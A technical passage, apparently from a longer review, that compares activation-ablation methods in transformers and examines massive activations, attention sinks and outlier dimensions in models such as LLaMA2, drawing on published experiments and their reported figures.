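Resampling from random tokens can also disturb positions the experimenter did not mean to study. If the coordinate receives a random replacement at every token, then on average about one ordinary token per text receives the value 2,557. If the other coordinates at that token have a root mean square of 0.5, RMSNorm would divide them by 40 instead of 0.5, and the later layers would receive a vector in the middle of the text that resembles a first token's.

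Mean ablation over all tokens removes the difference between the first token and the rest, so it is a legitimate test of whether the model needs that difference, which may count as content about position. A mean over first tokens keeps the difference and tests only for content about the text. The two tests can give opposite results for the same model, so a published result is hard to interpret without a stated averaging set.

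Choosing replacement values by token position works for the first token, but not for LLaMA2-7B's massive activations at the first full stop or line break, because its position varies between texts. Suppose this token comes twelfth in 5% of texts, and the coordinate is 800 there and zero at the twelfth token of every other text. The mean over twelfth tokens is then 40, so mean ablation would remove 95% of the value in the first group and add 40 in the second. The experimenter has to average over tokens with the same role, here the first full stops and line breaks, whatever their position.

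Miller and colleagues show the same dependence in a model whose workings are fully known. They use Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, with no training. After each character, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. For "xaxb" the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The connection from the input to the model's working attention head supplies only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling this connection from another string changes nothing. Zeroing it removes the positions, which the program needs.

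Whether the connection belongs to the mechanism thus depends on the ablation. Researchers had earlier benchmarked three algorithms that search for the necessary connections. The algorithms used resampling, or an approximation of it, but the benchmark's list of correct connections was based on zero ablation, so all three appeared to miss some. When Miller and colleagues used the list that is correct for resampling, and had all three algorithms ablate connections instead of whole components, each recovered it perfectly.

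The effect of mean ablation depends on which texts the mean is taken over, as well as which positions. Suppose an outlier dimension is always 30 in English prose and always 50 in computer code. An experimenter who both computes the mean and tests the model on Wikipedia articles will replace 30 with 30 and find no effect, even though the model could still be using the dimension to distinguish prose from code. A mean over both kinds of text would have revealed this. Miller and colleagues point out that mean ablation on the prompts about Mary and John preserves whatever makes the model produce a name at all, since every prompt calls for one, while zero ablation can destroy it.

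The effect of optimal ablation also depends on which tokens share a constant. If the experimenter fits one constant for first tokens, it can be close to 2,557 and the model should hardly change. If every token has to share one constant, it can't match both 2,557 at the first token and the near-zero values at the rest. The damage may then be large even though the coordinate is the same for every text.

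### Values that clash with the rest of the vector

A mean over the right set can still be a value that the model never produces. The coordinate that is 1,000 for singular subjects and 1,001 for plural ones has a mean of 1,000.5. Later layers might respond to that value in a harmless, intermediate way, or in a way that suits neither case. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) show a real example in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. In RoBERTa, one entry of an attention layer's internal output has two frequent values, neither of them at zero. They propose replacing each activation with its most frequent value, which they call peak ablation. They find this value by sorting the activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one.

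Peak ablation avoids values that lie between two peaks, but it always uses the tallest peak. If a coordinate has one peak for singular subjects and a slightly taller one for plural subjects, the model will receive the plural value for every sentence. Like mean ablation, peak ablation depends on the averaging set. For the massive activation, the most frequent value over all tokens is close to zero, so peak ablation over that set would also amount to zeroing.

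Resampling inserts a value that the coordinate actually takes, but that value may not fit the other coordinates. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled method because each replacement is a naturally occurring set of activations, and so more likely to preserve properties such as outliers. In their experiment, they replaced the entire output of an attention layer, so all of its coordinates came from the same prompt. Their argument does not extend to resampling a single coordinate, because the new value comes from one text and the rest of the vector from another.

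Resample ablation can disrupt the nearly fixed ratios between massive activations. In a text where the two largest in LLaMA2-7B are both one standard deviation above their average magnitude, they would be 2,698 and −1,590. Resampling only the larger one from a text where it is one standard deviation below average would change it to 2,416. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the ratio of their magnitudes would fall from 1.70 to 1.52.

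RMSNorm removes changes that the two activations share, but not a change to only one of them. Resampling one activation moves the normalized values from 55.1 and −32.5 to 53.5 and −35.2, and makes the other coordinates about 8% larger. This turns the normalized vector by 2.8 degrees, whereas natural variation between texts leaves its direction almost unchanged. Zeroing turns the vector by about 89 degrees, so resampling one coordinate is still far gentler. But if resampling caused a small loss in performance, the cause could be the changed ratio between the two activations and not any information in the coordinate. Replacing both activations with their values from the same text would preserve the ratio.

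The problem is more serious when coordinates carry redundant information. Suppose two coordinates both encode whether the subject is singular, and half of all subjects are. Resampling one of them makes it contradict the other in half of the draws, which never happened in training. This may degrade the model's output more than changing both to "plural" would. Resampling the pair jointly avoids the contradiction, though other parts of the hidden state may still indicate a singular subject.

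Li and Janson argue that some mismatch is nearly unavoidable. The value of one neuron can usually be recovered almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement produces a vector that the model would practically never compute. They do not conclude that every ablation is invalid, because a mismatch matters only if later computation responds to it. Replacing 2,557 with 2,560 would be harmless if the later layers handled both the same way. An experimenter who wants to avoid clashes should therefore worry less about whether a vector is strictly possible than about whether later layers still work normally on it.

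### Published comparisons of the methods

Mean ablation can do more damage than zeroing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared the two in convolutional image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced more and more feature maps, each of which is the grid of outputs that one filter produces across an image. They used either zeros or the maps' averages, computed separately for each point of the grid. Zeroing was significantly less damaging, so they used it in all their other experiments.

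They offer no explanation, but the networks' design suggests one. A function called ReLU follows each hidden layer and turns every negative number into zero. Zero is therefore a common output and typically means that the filter has not found its pattern. If the filter sometimes responds, its average output is positive, so for every image, mean ablation gives later layers a weak signal that the pattern is present. The situation is the same as in the example of true and false statements, where zero was the best constant and the mean was the worst of the methods.

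Zeroing is unlikely to have this advantage for outlier dimensions, since many of them stay far from zero and keep the same sign. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a unit at a value it is highly unlikely to take would probably hurt performance drastically. Zero is one of the most likely values for a filter followed by ReLU, but the massive activation at the first token never takes that value.

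In language models, the choice of replacement value made little difference for units that centre on zero. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen entries of the attention layers' internal outputs. In Mistral-7B, replacing half of these entries raised the loss from 1.89 to 2.35 with the most frequent value, 2.43 with the mean and 2.49 with zero. Most of the entries' values are spread symmetrically around zero, so the three replacement values were usually close together. The order was the same in OPT-1.3B, while a Vision Transformer showed no significant difference between the three.

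Resampling did much more harm, with losses between 4.52 and 5.88 in Mistral-7B. Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacements from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model, but tested on ordinary text. The losses probably reflect the source of the replacements as well as the method, so they do not show that resampling from comparable text is worse than zeroing. When the researchers ablated 90% of the entries in RoBERTa, the order of the methods changed. Zeroing gave the highest accuracy, at 11.2%, compared with 10.5% for the mean and 6.4% for the most frequent value.

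The choice matters more when researchers test a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly performs a task on its own. They keep the circuit intact, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. For a GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentences about Mary and John, the original researchers reported that 87% of the model's preference for the right name remained. They used means from prompts with three different names, with about seven examples for each sentence template.

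When Miller and colleagues repeated the test with variations, resampled values gave systematically lower scores than means. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole components but not the connections between them. Scores also rose steadily as they computed the means from more prompts. Both results agree with the linear example, in which a mean over few inputs still contains some of their variation and a resampled value contains all of it. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%, though those choices also included which connections and token positions to ablate. A score of 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to measure it.

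Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement can change how good the same circuit appears. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, they found circuits no larger than the published one that deviated 84% to 85% less than it did from the intact model, which makes the published circuit look poor. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size deviated only 29% less. They infer that the published circuit contains most of the important parts and had looked worse because of spoofing by the ablated components. This is plausible, but the optimal constants are fitted to the task, so they may help reproduce behavior that the circuit must produce by itself under the other methods.

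In the most recent of these comparisons, the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly mattered. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. They identified the circuits with two methods and measured how far accuracy fell when they set a circuit's components to zero. They then repeated the main experiments with means and specified the averaging set exactly. For each token position, they averaged over versions of the task's prompts altered to change the correct answer. For positions beyond the end of the longest prompt, they used an average over all positions.

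For circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 with both methods of finding circuits. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80. Li and Subramani's conclusions also held: circuits of large components are about as important for other tasks as for their own, while circuits of neurons are much more specific. Mean ablation showed the specificity of neuron circuits somewhat more clearly. For neuron circuits found with one of the two methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 36.1 points more than ablating another task's, compared with 29.4 points under zero ablation.

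A high correlation means that the same ablations were the most harmful under both methods, but the size of the losses can still differ. In the two Llama models, one measure of how much the neuron circuits matter fell from about 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.36 and 0.39 under mean ablation. Li and Subramani also ablated many units together, which can ruin a task whatever the replacement is. Their result is good evidence that zero ablation ranked these circuits fairly, but it does not extend to a single outlier coordinate, where zero and the mean can differ by thousands.

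## Massive activations: indispensable and almost constant

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of two models to zero and, separately, to their means. They found that the values can be indispensable even though their variation from text to text hardly matters.

### Zero and mean at the same positions

As before, they edited each model only at the layer where the massive activations first appear. They computed the means over 100 sequences from RedPajama, an open collection of training text. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

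| Model | Replacement | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

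Zeroing eliminates both models' abilities. Random guessing would score about 40% on average, because three of the five tests offer two answers per question and the other two usually offer four.

Sun and colleagues also zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and this did no harm. This control has the same weakness as the random dimensions in BERT: the median value of 0.2 is about 13,000 times smaller than the largest massive activation, so zeroing it is a much smaller edit. Replacing the massive activations with their means is a much better comparison because it edits the same coordinates at the same layer.

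The means came from RedPajama, but replacing the activations with them did not noticeably raise perplexity on encyclopedia articles, web pages or books. If the activations typically had very different values in articles and novels, and the model used that difference, using the same mean for both should have raised perplexity on at least one collection. All three collections are mostly prose, so the experiment provides little evidence about computer code.

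The activations vary somewhat. In LLaMA2-13B the larger one averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, or 1.1% of its size, compared with 5.5% in LLaMA2-7B. Sun and colleagues stress how small this variation is relative to the mean. In absolute terms, however, the standard deviation of 141 in LLaMA2-7B is 470 times that of a coordinate of median size, so the variation could carry a lot of information. The evidence that the model hardly uses it comes from the mean replacement and from the fact that normalization cancels changes that the activations share.

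### The same test in eighteen models

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test on 18 models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). They ran each model with and without the special start marker that many models expect before a text. They also averaged the massive activations at the first token separately from those at later tokens, because their magnitudes differ greatly. With the marker, 17 of the models had massive activations. The table gives perplexity on WikiText for 12 of them.

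| Model | Unmodified | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
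| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |

Setting the massive activations to their mean is harmless in every row, while the effect of setting them to zero ranges from nothing to total failure. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for LLaMA2. Gemma-7B's perplexity after zeroing is far larger than any vocabulary, so the model must be giving the correct tokens almost no probability. For LLaMA2-7B, Owen and colleagues found a perplexity in the thousands, where Sun and colleagues had found infinity. The infinite value is probably a numerical overflow, and both results mean that the model no longer works.

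All of these models have activations above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, so size alone does not predict whether zeroing them will harm a model. Gemma-3-12B's activations exceed the limit of the 16-bit number format, about 65,500, yet zeroing them raised perplexity only from 5.49 to 5.52. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, zeroing them raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172.25.

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models will break when the activations are zeroed. They did notice a weak pattern in which zeroing tends to do more harm where the activations rise abruptly in the early layers, stay level and then fall abruptly at the end. Gemma-7B is an exception because its activations also spike in the last layer.

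The pattern may come partly from the intervention. In OPT and Phi-2 the large values build up gradually over many layers, but the experimenters zeroed them only where they first appeared. Later layers could then have restored most of each value, so the two models may still depend on their massive activations. This explanation fits GPT-2 less well if the small version resembles GPT-2 Medium, where the first token's hidden state grows mostly in one layer.

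Phi-2 is a doubtful case for another reason. Its perplexity of 64 is twice that of the much smaller GPT-2, probably because Owen and colleagues tested it on passages of 4,096 tokens, although it was built for at most 2,048.

Without the start marker, replacing the massive activations with their mean was no longer harmless everywhere. In Gemma-3-4B, it raised perplexity on WikiText from 8.47 to 9.00, while zeroing raised it to 267. In Gemma-3-12B, it raised perplexity on C4 from 24.91 to 26.75, about 60% of the increase caused by zeroing.

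These are two of the three models in which Owen and colleagues found massive activations at ordinary words, such as "polished" and "cold". The models may rely on the variation at such words. The averaging set may also have been too broad, since one mean for all later tokens may be far from the usual value at any particular word. Replacing the activations with their mean barely affected the third model, Falcon-7B.

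Omitting the marker also removed all massive activations from Gemma-7B, and the perplexity of the otherwise unmodified model rose from 6.40 to 3.1 × 10⁸. One would expect this if the model depends on a constant it stores at the marker. But the model had presumably almost never processed text without the marker in training, which alone could explain the failure.

### From a constant vector to a constant output

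The constant does much of its work in attention, where each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token.

At a token with massive activations, normalization leaves a vector with only a few sizeable entries, which are nearly the same every time. The key is the product of this vector and the head's key weights $W^K$. Only the columns for the outlier coordinates $O$ contribute much:

$$k_s \approx \sum_{j\in O}\tilde h_j\,W^K_j .$$

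Here $\tilde h_j$ is the normalized value of coordinate $j$, and $W^K_j$ is the column that multiplies it. Since both are nearly fixed, the key $k_s$ is nearly fixed too. The same holds for the value vector $v_s$.

A later token $t$ compares its query $q_t$ with every available key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$p_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})},$$

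where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that from layer 3 onwards most scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while scores for keys with massive activations are slightly positive. This small difference is enough to create an attention sink. If the sink scores 1 and each of 1,000 ordinary tokens scores −8, the sink receives 89% of the attention.

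Some heads have no sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the positions of queries and keys in individual heads. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. They show one head without a sink, where the queries are about equally far from both.

The head's output is the weighted sum of all the values. It splits into a contribution from the sink and one from everything else:

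$$o_t = p_{t,s}\,v_s + (1-p_{t,s})\,\bar v_t ,$$

where $\bar v_t$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Sun and colleagues measured the first part in LLaMA2-7B for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The sinks are the word "Summer" and the first full stop. Their combined contribution was almost identical at every later token. In layers 3, 15 and 30 it was also very similar across four other texts. Attention in LLaMA2 has no explicit bias, but it adds nearly the same vector each time, so Sun and colleagues call this an implicit bias term.

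Zeroing the massive activations gives the first token an ordinary key. In the numerical example, its score would fall from 1 to about −8. The head would then lose the constant $p_{t,s}v_s$, and the share of attention going to all the other tokens would rise from 11% to almost 100%. Their contribution to the output would therefore grow ninefold, even though the edit did not change those tokens. The softmax's shared denominator causes this side effect, just as the shared divisor does in normalization.

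The term is not perfectly constant, however. The vector $v_s$ hardly changes, but its weight $p_{t,s}$ depends on the later token's query. A head could put 95% of its attention on the sink when no other word is relevant, and 20% when one is. The fixed key and value then serve as a default whose weight varies with the text. Because the query produces this variation, the massive activation itself does not need to vary.

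### Networks with another place for the constant

If massive activations only supply this default, a network with another source for it should not develop them. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving every attention head in a small GPT-2 one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$, which belong to no token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

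The network learns both vectors in training. After 50,000 steps it performed as well as a standard GPT-2 trained the same way. Sun and colleagues report a perplexity of 3.04 for both models, but that is implausibly low for a perplexity, so it must be the loss. The standard model had massive activations, and so did a third model with a learned extra token at the start of each text. The model with explicit keys and values had none, and most of its attention went to the extra slot.

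Three simpler changes did not prevent massive activations. The first fixed the extra key and value at zero, so a head could reduce its total attention to the other tokens but not add a constant. The second extended the queries and keys by one learned feature. The third added a learned constant directly to the attention output, which should have been enough if the network needed only a constant output. The network probably also needs a target that can draw attention away from the other tokens, though each result comes from one small model.

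The successful remedy did not carry over to a larger model. Owen and colleagues trained networks with explicit extra key and value vectors on 50 to 100 billion tokens. In GPT-2 the massive activations shrank again, but the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, throughout training. In a one-billion-parameter model of the LLaMA type, the largest activation was 1,512 with the extra vectors and 1,416 without them. Attention went mainly to the extra vectors in layers 3 to 6 but then moved back to the start marker.

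Owen and colleagues therefore conclude that the remedy depends on the architecture. By their own definition the case is less clear, because the median activation also rose, from 0.8 to 3.1. If the largest value and the 3.1 median come from the same hidden state, the largest value is only about 490 times the median and no longer counts as massive. But the large value is still there, which matters more here.

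Changes to normalization worked better. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also recorded the sink ratio, which measures how widespread attention sinks are, for their seven-billion-parameter models.

| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
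| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Standard, trained only to predict positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three normalization variants have far smaller outliers but about as many attention sinks, or more. So a network can form a sink and predict just as well without a huge value in the residual stream.

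The gates help explain what sinks are for. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number, so it can reduce that output directly. When this number depended on the current hidden state, the sinks and the massive activations nearly disappeared. When it was the same for every input, the sinks remained and the largest activation was only halved. This supports the idea that heads use the sink to reduce their output depending on the text. That mechanism has a constant part and a part that varies with the text.

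In the last row, training only on later positions reduced the sink ratio to 13%, but the largest activation grew tenfold. This result is harder to explain, because massive activations should have shrunk if they existed only to create attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the two often occur together because of the standard architecture and training, not because one requires the other.

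A trained model may also tolerate somewhat weaker sinks. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, where the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction for every text once the massive activation has formed. They partly weakened the sinks by masking some of the dimensions that RMSNorm scales up most before attention. Scores on five tests rose slightly, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, without further training.

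### An architecture in which the outlier returns

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, reaches a less favourable conclusion about removing outliers through model design. The paper's premise is that the residual stream serves both as a workspace for intermediate results and as the state from which the model makes its final prediction. If massive activations are a workaround for the conflict between these two roles, separating the roles should remove the massive activations.

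Vemula's architecture, Ledger Residuals, therefore has two streams. Layers can write to and erase from the working stream $D$, but they can only add to the answer stream $C$:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

The gate $c_\ell$ controls how much each step adds, and $P$ is a learned linear map. By the end of training, the model predicts from $C$ alone. The table gives results for models with 290 million parameters. "Relative size" compares the largest dimension's average magnitude with that of the median dimension. "First-token concentration" compares the outlier's magnitude at the first token with its average over all tokens.

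| Model | Relative size | First-token concentration | Share of layers where the same dimension is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Standard with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Ledger, answer stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Ledger with a stronger penalty on writing to the answer stream | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

An outlier appeared in the answer stream, on the same dimension as in the working stream. It was smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated at the first token. To make writing to the answer stream rarer, a penalty six times as strong was tried, and the outlier became even more concentrated. Vemula infers that the model needs this feature and will rebuild it in whichever stream it uses to make predictions.

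The evidence for that inference is weak. The answer stream is a sum of transformed copies of the working stream, and $P$ starts training as the identity map, which leaves its input unchanged. An outlier in $D$ will therefore pass into $C$ unless training removes it, whether or not the prediction depends on it. Vemula did not ablate the outlier to check. The standard model also lacks the feature that the new architecture supposedly rebuilds. Its concentration of 1.01 means that the outlier is about as large at the first token as elsewhere.

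The study's measure of size averages over tokens, so it is not comparable with the threshold of 1,000 times the median. The models are small, with one training run per design, and those with 290 million parameters even had a higher perplexity (about 56) than those with 160 million (about 41). The study does show that separating the answer stream is not enough to keep outliers out of it, but this does not outweigh the evidence from larger models that performed normally with much smaller activations.

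### Does a constant value mean no content?

Mean replacement leaves LLaMA2's average performance intact, but an average can hide rare uses. The 7B model's perplexity on WikiText rounds to 5.47 with and without the replacement, so the two values could differ by almost 0.01, an increase in loss of about 0.0018 per token. If the whole increase fell on one token in 1,000, the correct token would become about six times less likely in those places. Measuring the loss on the texts where a suspected rare use would matter would test for it more directly.

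The values' locations are a larger gap, although there is little to learn from them at the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each of the 32,000 items in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 31,887 of them produced massive activations. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. That map moves almost any word towards the direction that triggers the massive activation.

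Where massive activations occur among later tokens depends on the text. A full stop can trigger the same process because it attends mostly to itself in the early layers, almost as if nothing came before it. In LLaMA2-70B, Sun and colleagues found massive activations at numbers such as "2", but only in some contexts, such as dates and years. Replacing massive activations with their mean does not test whether the model uses these locations, because it inserts the mean wherever a massive activation already occurs.

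The location of a massive activation could plausibly matter. While the activation is present, normalization makes the token's other coordinates very small, so later tokens receive the constant from it and almost nothing about the word. Sun and colleagues suggest that models store the constant at full stops and line breaks because little meaning is lost there. More could be lost at a word like "cold", unless earlier layers have already passed its meaning on to other tokens.

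One could test this in LLaMA2-7B by removing the massive activations at the first full stop while keeping those at the first token. The model may still perform well, because it already handles texts with no full stop or line break, where only the first token has massive activations. LLaMA2-13B avoids the problem because its massive activations occur only at the first token, so its results are the cleanest evidence that a language model can depend on a value without using it to carry information about the text.

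Image models allow an even more demanding test. Some vision transformers have extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. "Vision Transformers Need Registers," which introduced them, suggested that they collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced every coordinate of every register, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, changed from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest of four models and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. Registers also have fixed positions, so after this replacement neither their values nor their positions could convey anything about the image. The registers therefore work as constants, at least for this task.

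### Resistance to small perturbations

Massive activations may also have effects that perplexity on ordinary text does not measure. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose that these activations protect a network against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input chosen to alter its output.

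Their argument concerns the units in a feed-forward network. A ReLU unit switches on when its input $w\cdot x+b$ becomes positive. The distance between a hidden state $x$ and the switching point is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A very large coordinate can keep this distance large. If the coordinate is 1,000 and the unit's weight on it is 0.1, it adds 100 to the unit's input, so a small perturbation elsewhere cannot switch the unit. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that the distance exceeds any chosen amount once the coordinate is large enough, provided every unit has a substantial weight on that coordinate. The proof covers networks without attention or normalization.

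The experiment compared zeroing the four or six largest activations with zeroing the same number of random ones. It measured accuracy, the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, and local complexity (the number of switching points close to the input).

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
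| Small vision transformer | Four largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| Small vision transformer | Four random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT trained on Shakespeare | Four largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT trained on Shakespeare | Four random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia-160M | Six largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
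| Pythia-160M | Six random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The largest activations clearly matter more for stability than random ones do, but possibly not for the reason proposed. Zeroing also cuts accuracy, by more than half in the GPT model, and a damaged model may make less confident predictions that are easier to change. In models with normalization, removing a dominant value also shrinks the divisor, so a perturbation of the other coordinates is larger when it reaches the next weights. Fahradyan and colleagues also followed Pythia-1.4B through training and found that large activations emerged at about the same time as resistance to attacks, but this is only a correlation.

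Unlike in LLaMA2, the large values in the GPT and Pythia models occur at every token. They are closer to outlier dimensions than to massive activations in the strict sense, so the findings may not apply to LLaMA2.

Even if the proposal is right, the large value need not carry information, because the coordinate in the proof could have the same value for every input and still keep the units away from their switching points. The comparison in the table only replaces the large activations with zero, so it cannot separate the effect of the constant from that of the variation. Repeating the attack with the large activations set to their means would separate the two. If the constant alone provides the protection, the share of unchanged predictions should stay the same.

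## Outlier dimensions whose values do vary with the input

The massive activations of LLaMA2-13B are nearly the same for every text, and replacing them with their average does no harm. But the value of an outlier dimension that is large at most tokens may change a lot with the word the model is reading or about to predict, and the model could depend on that change. The best evidence that outlier dimensions do something specific comes from the last step before prediction.

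### Outliers that favour frequent words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and had it predict the first token of the next word. They ranked the last-layer activations by absolute value and called the top 1% extreme. A dimension counts as an outlier if its median across the passages is an extreme value. This yields 4 to 38 outlier dimensions per model, out of 3,584 to 5,120. Because the rule uses the median, it favours dimensions whose values are usually large and of the same sign, which are most likely to contain a large constant.

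The researchers then set the outliers to zero, the only replacement value they tried. The slope in the table measures how steeply the number of times a model predicts a token rises with the token's frequency in Wikipedia, on logarithmic scales. If the slope is 1 and one token is ten times as common as another, the model predicts it ten times as often.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, intact → zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted, intact → zeroed | Slope, intact → zeroed |
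|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 | 1.35 → 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 | 1.23 → 1.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 | 1.26 → 0.86 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 | 1.24 → 0.64 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 | 1.22 → 0.95 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 | 1.34 → 1.25 |
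| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 | 1.30 → 1.26 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 | 1.27 → 1.72 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outliers makes the model predict common words less often and rare words more often. When one token is ten times as common as another, intact Pythia predicts it about 22 times as often, but only 5.5 times as often with the outliers zeroed. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Of the last three models, OPT and Gemma lose little accuracy without their outliers, while Stable-12B loses the most of all and shifts towards predicting common words.

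The reverse experiment fits the same account. When Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted 195 different tokens. It predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for 5,015.

This shift away from frequent words is stronger evidence than a general collapse, because it fits far fewer explanations than a rise in loss does. If the model simply could no longer use the context, we would expect the opposite shift, since the best guess without context is a common word.

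Macocco and colleagues multiply the values directly by the unembedding matrix to get the logits, so the values appear to be those after the final normalization. Zeroing some of them therefore doesn't rescale the rest, and no later layer remains that could malfunction on an unfamiliar input, so neither can explain the effect of zeroing. Zeroing only removes the outliers' contribution to each token's logit.

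### A preference that hardly depends on the context

Outliers are large in most contexts, including those where a rare word should come next. Macocco and colleagues considered two ways a model could still predict the rare word. The outliers could lower the probability of frequent words in such contexts, or they could keep raising it while the other dimensions outweigh their effect.

To decide between the two, they split each logit into the part from the outliers and the part from everything else. In the contexts where Pythia predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when the model predicts "the". They add only a little to the logit of "States", which is higher overall because of a large contribution from the other dimensions. Four other models showed the same pattern, but in OPT and Gemma the outliers' contributions sum to about zero. Macocco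 and colleagues conclude that outliers act "like a constant term" and that the other dimensions have to counterbalance them.

That conclusion makes the finding much weaker as evidence for content about the text. With each outlier split into its mean and its variation, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}_t(x)=\underbrace{\sum_{i\in O}m_i\,u_{ti}}_{\text{same for every text}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\in O}d_i(x)\,u_{ti}}_{\text{varies with the text}}+\sum_{i\notin O}h_i(x)\,u_{ti},$$

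where $u_{ti}$ is token $t$'s entry in the unembedding matrix. The first sum works as a bias on the vocabulary. Like the spam filter's bias, it reflects frequencies in the training data and nothing about the passage at hand. Zeroing removes the first two sums, while mean ablation would remove only the second.

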